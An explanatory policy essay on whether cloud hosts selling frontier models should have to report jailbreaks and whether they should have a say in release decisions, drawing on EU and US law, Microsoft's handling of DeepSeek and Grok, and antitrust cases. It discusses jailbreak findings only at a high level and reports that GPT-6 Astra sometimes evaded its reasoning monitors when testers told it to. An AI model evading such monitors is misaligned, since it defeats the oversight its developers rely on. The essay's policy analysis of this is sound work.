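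The two US state laws apply to the company that trains a model. California defines a frontier developer as one that has used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes harm from a catastrophe (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage) and some cases in which a model escapes control or deceives its developer. A jailbreak found in testing fits none of these. Members of the public can report incidents to the state's emergency office, so a host may report there too, but it doesn't have to.

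New York's legislature originally passed a broader definition that could include a critical failure of a model's technical controls if the failure showed an increased risk of severe harm. That might have covered a very serious jailbreak. But the governor signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would bring the bill closer to California's law. Even the broader version put the duty on the developer.

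### A host in Dublin finds a jailbreak a week before launch

Suppose a US developer plans to launch a new model on Monday 18 January 2027, and a cloud company in Dublin will sell it. On Monday 11 January, the cloud company's red team finds a jailbreak that gets the model to write working attacks on hospital computer systems. No public model can do this. The team reproduces the jailbreak several times, and nobody outside the cloud company knows about it.

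Under the AI Act, the developer must assess and reduce the risks of a model this powerful, so it can't ignore the jailbreak after learning of it. But the host doesn't have to tell the developer. The model isn't a high-risk system, so the rules for distributors don't apply. Nobody has suffered harm, so there is no serious incident to report to the AI Office.

The Cyber Resilience Act's duty on distributors begins 11 months after the launch and probably doesn't cover a model in the cloud. The product liability rules will apply to the model once it goes on sale, but there is no injured person to make a claim. The host didn't train the model, so it has no duty under the California or New York law. None of the laws in the table requires the Dublin company to contact the developer before Monday.

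A host's contract may require it to report weaknesses to the developer. For example, the host might have to report a reproduced jailbreak within 24 hours. If the contract covers only confidentiality and payment, the host can start selling the model on schedule without telling the developer what it found.

A tool for attacking hospitals does not trigger a legal deadline, but one could have applied if the team had found a bug in the host's own software that had exposed early users' personal data, such as their names. EU data protection law requires a company that handles data for its customers to tell them about a breach without undue delay. Those customers then generally have 72 hours to tell the regulator.

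Suppose the host stays silent, and in February criminals use the jailbreak to shut down a hospital. The developer must report this to the AI Office. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, it may have as little as two days to do so if the attack seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. But that period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, and the prompts that prove it may be on the host's servers. If the Dublin company, like AWS, doesn't share stored prompts with developers, the developer may not find out unless the host chooses to tell it. Shutting down one hospital probably wouldn't count as a catastrophe under California law.

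### Whether the law should require a warning

Hosts have financial reasons not to report a weakness. Cloud companies keep a fee when they sell Claude, and their sales produced 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Amazon also owns roughly 9% of Anthropic, and that stake may lose value if Amazon reports a serious weakness.

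Hosts can also have reasons to exaggerate. In its share filing, Anthropic called the cloud companies "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", and warned that they could favour their own models. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon may have reported Fable 5 because it was sincerely alarmed, but some analysts pointed out that it also has a stake in one of Anthropic's competitors.

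A legal duty to report would help with both problems. A host couldn't keep a serious finding quiet to protect its sales, and a developer would have less reason to suspect the host's motives, because the host would have to report similar flaws in every developer's models. The duty would also override agreements that forbid the host from warning anyone, since confidentiality clauses commonly allow disclosures the law requires.

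The main argument against a duty to report is that companies can avoid it by not testing. Suppose, using invented figures, that a red-team study costs a host $100,000 and has a one in five chance of finding a flaw the host must report. If each report costs $2 million in legal work and lost sales, the duty adds an expected $400,000 to each study, making it five times as expensive. A host with little other reason to test might well stop. Patients in the hospital example would then be worse off than if the host had tested the model and warned the developer voluntarily.

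Product safety law gives some idea of how strong this effect might be. In the United States, manufacturers, distributors and shops must tell the consumer safety regulator, generally within 24 hours, when they learn that a product may have a dangerous defect. That duty works partly because customers tell a shop about burning toasters even if it doesn't look for defects. A host learns about many jailbreaks only because it pays people to search for them, so it could avoid the duty much more easily by not searching.

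The rules on child sexual abuse material are a closer comparison. US law requires online services to report such material they know about, but doesn't require them to search for it. Facebook has searched anyway and made millions of reports a year, while Apple made only a few hundred in 2023. The services differ in many ways, including how much they encrypt, so the duty alone can't explain the gap. But the figures suggest that companies willing to search still do so when they must report what they find, and that the duty doesn't lead reluctant companies to start searching.

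A narrow duty would be safer than a broad one. If a host's staff reproduce a jailbreak in a frontier model, the law could require the host to tell the developer within 72 hours. The host wouldn't need to judge the severity first. The law could limit the duty to tell officials to weaknesses that attackers are already using, or that greatly increase what they can do. A site like Hugging Face wouldn't have to investigate every claim its users made about every model.

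The law would also have to make hosts better off reporting a weakness than not knowing about it. It could stop people from using a prompt, honest report as evidence that the host was at fault, and reserve penalties for hosts that hide what they know. That protection shouldn't cover a host that reports a flaw and then carelessly helps attackers exploit it. Hosts might still test too little, so developers would need to offer them early access and a contractual right to test. Under this rule, the Dublin company would have to warn the developer by Thursday 14 January, four days before the launch.

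## Should a hosting partner have a say in whether a model is released?

A hosting partner can delay a model on its own platform, add safeguards, limit who may use it or refuse to sell it, but it usually can't stop the developer from releasing the model elsewhere. A partner that finds a serious weakness before launch should have a right to a written answer from the developer. It shouldn't have a veto over the release, because it may own part of the developer, compete with it, or both.

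Microsoft's handling of two models in 2025, DeepSeek R1 and xAI's Grok 4, shows how a host uses the power it already has.

### How Microsoft handled DeepSeek R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1 in January 2025, and Microsoft added the model to its Azure catalogue the same month. Microsoft wrote in its launch post, *DeepSeek R1 is now available on Azure AI Foundry*, that R1 had undergone "rigorous red teaming and safety evaluations" but gave no results. It turned on a content filter by default and let customers opt out.

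Because the weights were public, Microsoft could also retrain R1, which it can't do with Claude. Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues at Microsoft trained a new version, MAI-DS-R1, on about 350,000 examples covering topics that R1 avoided, such as the pros and cons of population control. They added 110,000 examples meant to make it safer. The new version answered 99.3% of prompts on the avoided topics, about 2.2 times R1's rate. When they gave both versions 320 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful prompts, the new version produced harmful content less than half as often as R1. Its reasoning scores stayed the same. The researchers used a fixed list of requests, so we can infer little from their result about how the model would respond to an attacker who keeps rewording a prompt.

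Microsoft also kept selling the original. In *DeepSeek-R1-0528* (2025), its catalogue page for an updated R1, Microsoft told customers that the model was "less aligned than other models", meaning its makers seemed to have done less to make its behaviour safe. Microsoft also warned that the model's written reasoning could contain more harmful material than the final answer, and suggested hiding the reasoning from users.

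Microsoft was stricter with its own staff. Brad Smith, its president, told the Senate in May 2025 that employees could not use DeepSeek's app, according to Dataconomy's *Brad Smith testifies Microsoft blocked DeepSeek app for employees* (2025). Banning the app is compatible with hosting DeepSeek's model, because a model on Microsoft's servers doesn't send data to China. But the hosted model can still write insecure code or repeat propaganda. Smith also told senators that Microsoft had changed the model to remove "harmful side effects", but he gave no details. He may have meant MAI-DS-R1.

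In May 2026 Microsoft listed DeepSeek's R1 for retirement on 13 August, in a routine schedule that gave no safety reason. In late November it was still selling a newer DeepSeek model. Its catalogue page for that model, *DeepSeek-V4-Pro*, includes no safety finding from Microsoft, so customers can't tell whether Microsoft tested the model and found nothing unusual or didn't publish what it found. The US government had already banned DeepSeek from the systems of federal civilian agencies, under an order made public in October, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

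### How Microsoft handled Grok 4

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, just after its Grok chatbot had posted a series of pro-Hitler messages on X. Microsoft was preparing to sell the model and spent July attacking it. One source called some of the early results "very ugly", according to Dataconomy's *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (2025). Microsoft usually offers OpenAI's new models on the day they come out. It gave Grok 4 only to selected customers at first.

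The model reached Microsoft's other customers in September. In *Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry*, Microsoft described a month of work with xAI on safety and warned that Grok 4 was "not a deploy and forget model". Microsoft was blunter on its catalogue page, *Grok 4* (2025), where it reported that its tests had found Grok 4 less aligned than the other models it had evaluated and sold directly, with a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on jailbreak tests. It advised customers to add safety instructions, use Microsoft's content filter and test the model themselves.

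The delay of more than two months protected Microsoft's customers and reputation but no one else, because xAI had been selling Grok 4 directly since July.

Microsoft tightened its conditions for later versions. On 27 February 2026 it made Grok 4 generally available and began selling Grok 4.1 Fast, with a safety prompt that customers can't disable (Moneypenny, 2026, *Grok 4.0 Goes GA in Microsoft Foundry and Grok 4.1 Fast Arrives*). By the time it offered Grok 4.3, it had turned its advice into a requirement, and customers had to use both the safety instructions and the filter. Microsoft's *grok-4.3* reports "significantly higher jailbreak success rates" than for other models. Microsoft sold the model even though it admitted that these measures would probably not remove all the risks.

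Microsoft's published findings are hard to follow from one version to the next. Its page for Grok 4.2, *Grok 4.2 Reasoning*, includes a finding about Grok 4.1, which customers can't use to judge how the newer model performed. By August 2026 Microsoft was offering a preview of Grok 4.6, and the page for that model, *grok-4.6*, had no safety finding.

Microsoft had a possible motive to criticise Grok, since it held about 27% of xAI's competitor OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. But FAR.AI's independent tests in the summer of 2026 support Microsoft's judgement, since Grok 4.5 was the cheapest of the four models to jailbreak. This suggests that a year of public criticism from a major seller hadn't made xAI's safeguards as strong as its competitors'. Microsoft gave its customers useful information and some extra protection, but it had much less influence over what xAI released.

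### The joint Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft had a formal role in decisions to release OpenAI's models. The two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. Microsoft (2023) told the British government that they had defined levels of ability, and that a model reaching one of them needed a review before its first release or before either company built it into a product. The review included a search for abilities that nobody had yet measured. Microsoft said the companies had used the process for several models, including GPT-4.

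The board included people from both companies, but the companies' public descriptions don't make its membership or voting rules clear. In his Senate testimony, published in Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Smith said that on the board "we decide together whether something is safe to deploy". Microsoft then used a separate internal board to review its own products built on OpenAI's models. Smith didn't explain what happened when the companies disagreed, but each had a veto if "together" meant that both had to agree.

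In 2022, before GPT-4 was public, Microsoft tested a version of it on Bing users in India without the board's approval. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises a New Yorker investigation from April 2026. Microsoft at first denied that the Indian tests used GPT-4, but in June 2024 it told The New York Times that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of the model and that the board had approved the tests only afterwards.

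The episode came up again in May 2026 in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the model in India did not present a huge risk. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she worried about the precedent because the companies would need people to follow the process reliably once models became more powerful.

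A second dispute was about what the safety board had approved. Tasha McCauley, a former OpenAI director, testified that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had told OpenAI's directors that three variants of ChatGPT had been through the safety board. Only one had, according to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*. The Wall Street Journal had earlier described what seems to be the same episode as a disagreement in the winter of 2022 over three additions to GPT-4. The Journal reported that another director, Helen Toner, asked for proof of the approvals and found that two were missing.

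The jury sided with OpenAI and Altman, and Musk planned to appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). But the case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict doesn't settle what Altman told the directors. McCauley had also voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, which gives her a reason to defend that decision. If the companies published the safety board's records, her claim would be easy to check.

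It isn't public whether the board still exists. The latest clear evidence that it was operating is from May 2025, when Smith described it in the present tense. The companies have since renegotiated their partnership and may have replaced or dropped the board.

Even a working joint board might not control who can use a model, since a host can be less cautious than the developer about who its customers are. In November 2026 The Information reported that Microsoft was close to a $500 million deal to let the Chinese company ByteDance use OpenAI's models through Azure. OpenAI keeps most Chinese firms from using its AI, but Microsoft has the right to sell the technology and doesn't apply the same restrictions, according to CNA's *US lawmakers seek Microsoft briefing on reported AI deal talks with ByteDance*.

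### OpenAI's warning about Bing

The launch of Bing's chatbot is another example of a host moving faster than the developer wanted. Microsoft released the chatbot, which used an early version of GPT-4, on 7 February 2023. In June 2023, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the danger of rushing the model into Bing without training it further.

Within days, users found that the chatbot became hostile or strange in long conversations. It told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. On 17 February Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions. This was a crude fix, because it also cut off people using the chatbot for ordinary research.

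Microsoft may have considered the warning carefully and decided it could fix any problems after launch. It was trying to win search users from Google, and a delay would have given Google time to respond. The Journal's account relies on unnamed sources, and OpenAI's staff had an interest in appearing to have been cautious once the launch had gone badly. Microsoft has said the joint board reviewed GPT-4, but it isn't public whether anyone raised OpenAI's warning there.

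### What Amazon gains and loses from a warning

Amazon invests in Anthropic, sells it computing power, sells Claude to its own customers and competes with it through its own models, called Nova. It had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by the end of 2024 and holds a stake of roughly 9%. In November 2025 it also agreed to supply OpenAI with $38 billion of computing over seven years.

| Amazon's interest | What a public warning about Claude could do | Which way it pushes |
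|---|---|---|
| Its stake in Anthropic | Lower the value of the stake | Towards silence |
| Its sales of computing to Anthropic | Reduce them, if Anthropic has fewer users to serve | Towards silence |
| Its fees from selling Claude | Reduce them, unless customers switch to another model on Bedrock | Mostly towards silence |
| Its reputation with Bedrock customers | Protect it, if the flaw would otherwise have harmed them | Towards alarm |
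| Its own Nova models | Bring them customers | Towards alarm |
| Its business with OpenAI | Increase it, if users leave Claude for ChatGPT | Towards alarm |

The stake is probably the largest of these interests in the short run. If a warning reduced Anthropic's value by $10 billion, Amazon would lose about $900 million on paper.

The fees matter less than they seem to. Suppose, with invented figures, that Bedrock customers spend $100 million a month on a Claude model and AWS keeps 20%, or $20 million. If the model were withdrawn and customers moved all that spending to another developer's model on Bedrock at the same 20%, AWS would lose nothing. If they moved $30 million of it to Amazon's own Nova models and spent the rest elsewhere, AWS would take in $10 million more than before, ignoring the cost of running the models. A host with many models to sell can therefore criticise one of them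 without risking much revenue, which may help explain why Microsoft was so frank about Grok.

Different people in the company have these interests, so they don't add up to one motive. A salesperson with a Claude sales target has a reason to play down a flaw, and a manager on the Nova team has a reason to exaggerate it. The security researcher who found it may have neither interest. Amazon's stake in Anthropic didn't stop it from raising its finding with officials in June 2026. That doesn't rule out a competitive motive, but it is hard to see how Amazon would have expected to profit from a shutdown that also took Claude away from its own customers.

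Amazon could make its warnings more credible by letting its security team decide when to send one, without approval from the people who sell Claude or build Nova.

### What competition law allows

A host that decides alone not to sell a model faces fairly low legal risk. Microsoft, for example, didn't need anyone's agreement to hold back Grok 4. US law generally lets a company choose its business partners, although a dominant company has less freedom to refuse, especially in the EU.

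Agreements between companies are riskier. US and EU law both prohibit agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. Courts usually weigh the harm from an agreement between a supplier and its seller against the benefits. If Anthropic gives AWS two weeks to test a new model before AWS offers it on Bedrock, the arrangement affects one sales channel and has an obvious purpose. But AWS might also ask Anthropic to hold the model back from Google's cloud until AWS is satisfied. AWS would then be influencing what Google, its competitor for cloud customers, can sell.

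An agreement among Amazon, Microsoft and Google to refuse the same model would carry the most legal risk. Courts can treat a joint refusal by competitors as a boycott, and they can find some boycotts illegal without studying their effects in detail. Each company can read the same test results and reach the same conclusion, but it should do so independently.

Good intentions don't exempt an agreement from competition law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an engineers' association had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected that defence because it amounted to a claim that competition itself was harmful. An agreement among developers to slow down because racing makes AI unsafe could face the same objection.

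The same court's decision in *Allied Tube* (1988) dealt with a situation closer to a hosting partner's. A fire-safety association was considering whether to approve plastic tubing for electrical wires. Makers of steel tubing recruited about 230 people to join the association and vote against it, and the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. The steel companies could cite a real safety concern, since burning plastic can give off toxic fumes. The court still allowed a plastics company to win damages from one of them. It accepted that private safety standards can be valuable, but only when the process keeps people with a commercial interest from biasing the result.

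A release board that gave Amazon a vote on Claude would raise that concern directly, because Amazon sells a competing model, Nova. The board would be easier to defend if it published its criteria and neutral experts made the judgements. A host that tests a model before launch also learns roughly when it will appear and how good it is, and Amazon's Nova team could use both facts. The testers should therefore keep that information from the people who plan and price Amazon's own models.

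### Advice, a written answer or a veto

Suppose AWS tests the next Claude model and, ten days before launch, finds a jailbreak that gets the model to write working attacks on hospital systems. Anthropic thinks the attacks are no better than those from models already on the market.

| | Advice only | Right to a written answer | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic must do | Nothing | Reply before launch with its evidence and its decision | Wait until AWS agrees |
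| Who decides on the release | Anthropic | Anthropic | Both companies |
| What AWS can do if it still disagrees | Keep the model off Bedrock | Keep the model off Bedrock and show the reply to a neutral expert | Stop the release everywhere |
| Main weakness | Anthropic can ignore the warning | Anthropic can write an empty reply | AWS can block a competitor's product |

An advisory role is the simplest design and the easiest to start with. It works when the developer wants to know about problems, as developers often do. But OpenAI's warning about Bing seems to have been advice, and Microsoft launched on schedule. If people later disagree about how serious a warning was, they may have only their memories to rely on.

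The argument for a veto is that a developer close to launch is a poor judge of its own model. It has announced a date, its competitors are about to release something, and its staff have worked on the model for months. It can write a reply to a warning far more easily than it can delay the launch. On this view, the developer will give a serious warning proper attention only if someone else can block the release.

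AWS can already refuse to offer a model on Bedrock. A formal veto would add only the power to stop Anthropic from selling the model directly or through Google and Microsoft. Those are the sales where Amazon's commercial interests are hardest to separate from its safety concerns, and where the competition problems are worst. Amazon could also use the threat of a veto to bargain over something unrelated, such as the price of computing.

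Giving every large host a veto would also raise the chance of blocking a safe model by mistake. Suppose Amazon, Microsoft and Google each wrongly objected to one safe model in ten, and their mistakes were independent. The chance that at least one of them blocked a given safe model would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Requiring two of the three to object would reduce that to about 3%, but then a host that alone found a real danger couldn't stop the release.

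A veto also has to be enforceable. Microsoft ran Bing, so it could start the test in India without waiting for the joint board. A veto is most useful to a company that also controls the servers, but that company hardly needs one because it can already refuse to run the model.

Giving AWS a right to a written answer would avoid most of these problems. Anthropic would have to state whether it had reproduced the attack, what it had compared the results with, what it had changed, which risks remained and who had approved the launch. It would send the answer a few days before the launch, so AWS had time to decide whether to offer the model on Bedrock. Because the companies wouldn't be agreeing on a release date, the arrangement would be easier to defend under competition law.

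The history of the Deployment Safety Board suggests that a director at each company should also get a copy of the answer, so that the directors would notice if one were missing. According to the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's independent directors learned that Microsoft had skipped the review in India only because an employee stopped one of them in a hallway. A signed record of each approval would have let OpenAI's directors check Altman's claim about the three variants in minutes.

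The developer could still write an evasive answer, particularly if its lawyers worried that a frank one would later appear in court. A fixed list of questions would make this harder, because a missing comparison or a blank under "remaining risks" is easy to spot. AWS could then ask a neutral tester such as CAISI to examine the disputed point, but Anthropic would still make the final decision on release.

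A say in the release is little use to a partner that gets the finished model on launch day. AWS needs a version with the final classifiers at least two or three weeks before launch, and permission to attack it. Anthropic might resist, because every extra tester could leak details of the model's abilities to a competitor. To limit that risk, Anthropic could start by giving access to a small group of named AWS security staff who have no role in building Nova, Amazon's own family of models.

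## How should a warning change the decision to release?

After a warning, the developer should spend a few days checking the finding, then choose the mildest response that deals with any danger they confirm. Before launch, a delay of a few days usually does less harm than ignoring the warning or waiting for a full repair. After launch, a pause takes the product away from people who rely on it, so the developer needs stronger evidence to justify one, unless attackers are already exploiting the weakness.

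Suppose that the day before a new Claude model goes on sale, AWS reports a jailbreak that gets the model to write working attacks on hospital systems. Anthropic has to decide whether to launch, and its only evidence so far is AWS's report.

### Eight steps from the warning to the answer

| Step | Who acts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the finding | The developer's security team, and the host on its own platform | They make too few attempts or test a different version |
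| Compare it with existing tools | Testers from both companies | They use only tasks that weaker models can also do |
| Score it | Each company separately | A score of zero ends the discussion too early |
| Check it against the developer's release thresholds | The executive in charge of the release policy | No threshold covers the danger |
| Estimate the time and side effects of a repair | The engineers who would build it, with staff who know the customers | They forget the harmless requests it will block |
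| Choose a response | A named executive who doesn't run sales | The launch date reduces the choice to shipping or cancelling |
| Record the reasons | The same executive, before launch | Someone writes the record later to defend the outcome |
| Answer the partner | The developer's security contact | The answer arrives after the host has started selling the model |

Developers can easily give up too early when trying to reproduce a reported attack. If an attack works one time in ten, ten attempts will all fail about 35% of the time, and the developer may wrongly conclude that the partner made a mistake. With 30 attempts, the chance that all of them fail falls to about 4%.

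The early steps also need a deadline. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic promised to start deploying preliminary protections immediately after confirming that a jailbreak belonged to the most severe class. AWS welcomed these commitments. But the announcement set no time limit for confirming the severity, so an investigation could go on indefinitely without breaking the promise. A partner should ask for a result from the first three steps within about three days.

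A developer can often use a cruder fix while engineers work on a proper one. Anthropic's plans from 2024, which it still publishes with its policy updates, describe changing a model's instructions to reinforce its safety limits when a jailbreak can't be patched immediately (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic explained in July that it can also widen the safety margin of its classifiers. Both measures are quick, but they tend to block more legitimate work.

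Some of that harm falls on people who defend software. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argues that stricter filters leave the organisations that most need AI's help more exposed, because most of them will never qualify for Mythos. She compares the filters to the US export controls of the 1990s, which led browser makers to ship weak encryption that attackers could break. The comparison is strongest for filters that stay in place for months. A crude filter that lasts three days does much less damage, if someone is responsible for removing it.

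The record should state which evidence the decision depends on. If Anthropic launches because weaker models can write the same attacks on hospitals, it should name those models and keep the test results. If AWS later finds a harder task that the weaker models fail, Anthropic will know it has to reconsider.

### What a warning is worth before anyone checks it

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a partner examines 1,000 possible weaknesses, of which 100 are serious. It flags 90 of the serious ones and 270 of the 900 harmless ones. The developer therefore receives 360 warnings, and only 25% of them are about serious weaknesses. The partner catches most serious weaknesses, but most of its warnings are false alarms because harmless cases are much more common.

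Now suppose the developer can reproduce 90% of the serious findings and 30% of the harmless ones. Some harmless findings pass this test because the attack works but produces nothing dangerous. The developer then compares the reproduced findings with existing tools, correctly identifying a real gain for attackers in 90% of the serious cases and wrongly identifying one in 10% of the harmless cases.

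| Stage | Serious findings left | Harmless findings left | Chance that a remaining finding is serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partner flags it | 90 | 270 | 25% |
| The developer reproduces it | 81 | 81 | 50% |
| It gives attackers more than existing tools do | 73 | 8 | 90% |

Reproduction alone doubles the chance that the warning is about something serious, but only to 50%. The comparison is more informative in this example because it directly tests whether the finding matters.

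The two checks also discard 17 of the 90 serious findings. A finding that the developer fails to reproduce still has about a 5% chance of being serious, so the developer should ask the partner for more detail before closing the case. The 90% figure assumes that errors in the two checks are independent, so it will be wrong if the same tester uses the same poor set of tasks for both.

The chance that a flagged weakness is serious also depends on the share of possible weaknesses that are serious to begin with. If that share were 30%, a flag from the same partner would mean a 56% chance that the weakness was serious. This may help explain why officials and Anthropic reacted so differently to Amazon's report. Officials already believed the model behind Fable 5 was exceptionally dangerous, so they had reason to take even an unchecked warning seriously.

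### What the developers' release policies require

A release threshold is a level of ability at which a developer plans to add protections or hold a model back. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has four. They cover models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones, commit sabotage from a position of trust, or automate the work of top research teams. None covers cyberattacks, so the hospital jailbreak wouldn't reach any of them.

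Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the Responsible Scaling Policy, approve the company's risk reports and make the release decisions that follow from them. The policy doesn't mention findings from hosting partners. Anthropic's staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, but partners have no similar channel. Amazon couldn't act as an outside reviewer of the risk reports, because the policy excludes organisations with a financial interest in Anthropic. That rule is sensible, but it leaves hosts no formal way to submit evidence for the decision. The Responsible Scaling Officer also reviews major contracts, including deployment partnerships, and could use them to give partners a formal way to report their findings.

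Anthropic could extend another of its rules to partners' findings. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must also approve a risk report if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models already pose similar risks. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it called Amazon's finding minor because weaker models could do the same. But the rule applies only to reports on catastrophic risks, so it doesn't require anyone outside management to approve the dismissal of a jailbreak.

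OpenAI has thresholds for cyberattacks. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the highest threshold, Critical, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Such a model needs stronger safeguards during development and before release. When OpenAI updated the policy in 2025, it explained that an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews a model's abilities and safeguards and advises the company's leaders on whether to deploy it.

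In August, OpenAI was rewriting its main safety document, the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By November, a model had to pass one safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before public release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI's posts about GPT-5.6 and Astra describe outside testers and a process for handling new jailbreaks, but they give hosts no specific role in the release decision.

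A partner's finding can still matter for these thresholds, because it may show that a model can do more than the developer measured or that its safeguards are weaker than the developer believed. Both companies should add a rule that they will reopen the assessment a release depends on when a partner's finding has been reproduced.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both allowed themselves to go ahead if their competitors do. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the policy research institute GovAI. Since February 2026, Anthropic has promised to delay only in certain competitive situations, though it remains free to pause in others. It argues that if careful developers stop alone, the least careful ones will set the pace of development. OpenAI has also said that it may adjust its requirements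 if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The argument about competition has some force against a pause of a year or more, but it is a poor reason to ignore a partner's warning, because checking and fixing a jailbreak usually takes days or weeks.

### The choices between launching and withholding

| Response | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Release as planned, and disclose the weakness | The finding is real but adds little danger | GPT-6 Astra, which could sometimes evade monitoring |
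| Release with added safeguards | A repair or a cruder block is ready | Fable 5's return in July 2026 |
| Release to selected users | The danger depends mainly on who has the model | Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 |
| Delay | A repair is likely to work but isn't ready | GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 |
| Withhold from the public | No known safeguard is good enough | Amazon's stated policy for its own models that reach its cyberattack threshold |

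A developer can combine these responses. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. It released the model on 3 September to a limited set of organisations and planned to add paying ChatGPT users within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work.

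Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI warned customers that the new safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks that didn't appear to involve cybersecurity.

OpenAI also launched Astra with a weakness OpenAI itself had found. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers told Astra to evade the systems that monitor its written reasoning, it sometimes succeeded. In other tests, Astra broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Publishing both results lets a host decide which of its customers' systems the model should be able to reach.

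In the hospital example, if a classifier can recognise requests about hospital software, Anthropic might be able to launch the new model on time and send those requests to an older one. Some hospital programmers would get worse answers for a few weeks, but everyone else could use the new model normally.

### When a delay is worth its cost

A delay is worthwhile when

chance of misuse during the repair × extra harm beyond existing tools > benefit lost by waiting

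Suppose, again with invented numbers, that repairing the hospital jailbreak takes ten days. If Anthropic launches without the repair, there is a 5% chance that someone misuses the jailbreak in that time, and the misuse would do $2 billion more harm than attackers could do with existing tools. The expected extra harm is $100 million. Waiting costs $3 million a day in lost benefits, or $30 million over the ten days, so Anthropic should delay.

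| What changes | Chance of misuse | Extra harm | Expected harm | Benefit lost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | $2 billion | $100 million | $30 million | Delay |
| Misuse is half as likely | 2.5% | $2 billion | $50 million | $30 million | Delay |
| Waiting costs twice as much | 5% | $2 billion | $100 million | $60 million | Delay |
| Existing tools are nearly as good | 5% | $200 million | $10 million | $30 million | Launch |
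| Existing tools are just as good | 5% | $0 | $0 | $30 million | Launch |

The result depends mostly on the extra harm, which can range from nothing to billions of dollars, while the other inputs vary much less. If the extra harm is zero, waiting isn't justified, however likely misuse is. Anthropic doesn't need an exact figure. If the chance of misuse is 5% and waiting costs $30 million, it only needs to know whether the extra harm is above or below $600 million.

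The benefit lost by delaying a release should include more than Anthropic's revenue. A bank that waits ten days for a better model may find its own security holes ten days later. But Anthropic can measure its lost sales precisely and can only guess at the harm to a hospital, so it may give the sales too much weight. AWS's security team can challenge Anthropic's estimate of the harm.

The formula compares a delay only with a full launch, and limited access may be better than both. Suppose selling only to vetted customers preserves $12 million of the $30 million benefit and cuts the expected harm from $100 million to $5 million. Society would then gain $7 million, compared with a loss of $70 million from a full launch and no gain from a delay.

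### Models whose weights anyone can download

A developer that launches a hosted model too early can limit the damage by withdrawing it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but it can't withdraw published weights. OpenAI postponed a model with downloadable weights in July 2025 to run more safety tests, and Altman wrote that "once weights are out, they can’t be pulled back", Samaa TV reported.

For downloadable weights, the chance of misuse in the formula has to cover the years in which people could use a copy, not just the ten days of the repair as it did for the hosted model. It might therefore be 60% instead of 5%. With $2 billion of extra harm, the expected harm rises to $1.2 billion. The extra harm will shrink over those years as other tools catch up, but even if it were only $200 million, the expected harm would be $120 million, still four times the cost of waiting ten days.

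Repairing the jailbreak before release may not help much either, because users can often undo a model's refusal training. The developer should therefore test what the model can do without any safeguards. If the hospital attacks are still far better than those from existing tools, a ten-day delay won't solve the problem, and the developer should keep the weights private until other tools catch up or defences improve.

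### Anthropic's restriction of Mythos

In early March 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Anthropic, showed about 700 cybersecurity experts how he had used the company's AI to find and exploit a critical bug in Ghost, a program for publishing websites. He then demonstrated another in Linux, which runs billions of devices. He had never found a bug in either before. Two days later he wrote to colleagues, "I don’t think we should release Mythos yet", according to Hindustan Times' *The Hacker Sent by Anthropic to Calm the Government’s Nerves*. In a memo that month he called Mythos the first model that could find and exploit vulnerabilities at scale and argued for a slowdown.

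In April Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. The timing suggests that Carlini's advice influenced the decision, but the article doesn't establish how much, or who else gave the same advice.

Carlini's evidence was unusually strong because he had used the model on real, heavily tested software and found flaws that nobody had planted. He was also known as a sceptic, and in 2019 he had thought OpenAI unreasonable for suggesting that its GPT-2 model might be too dangerous to release.

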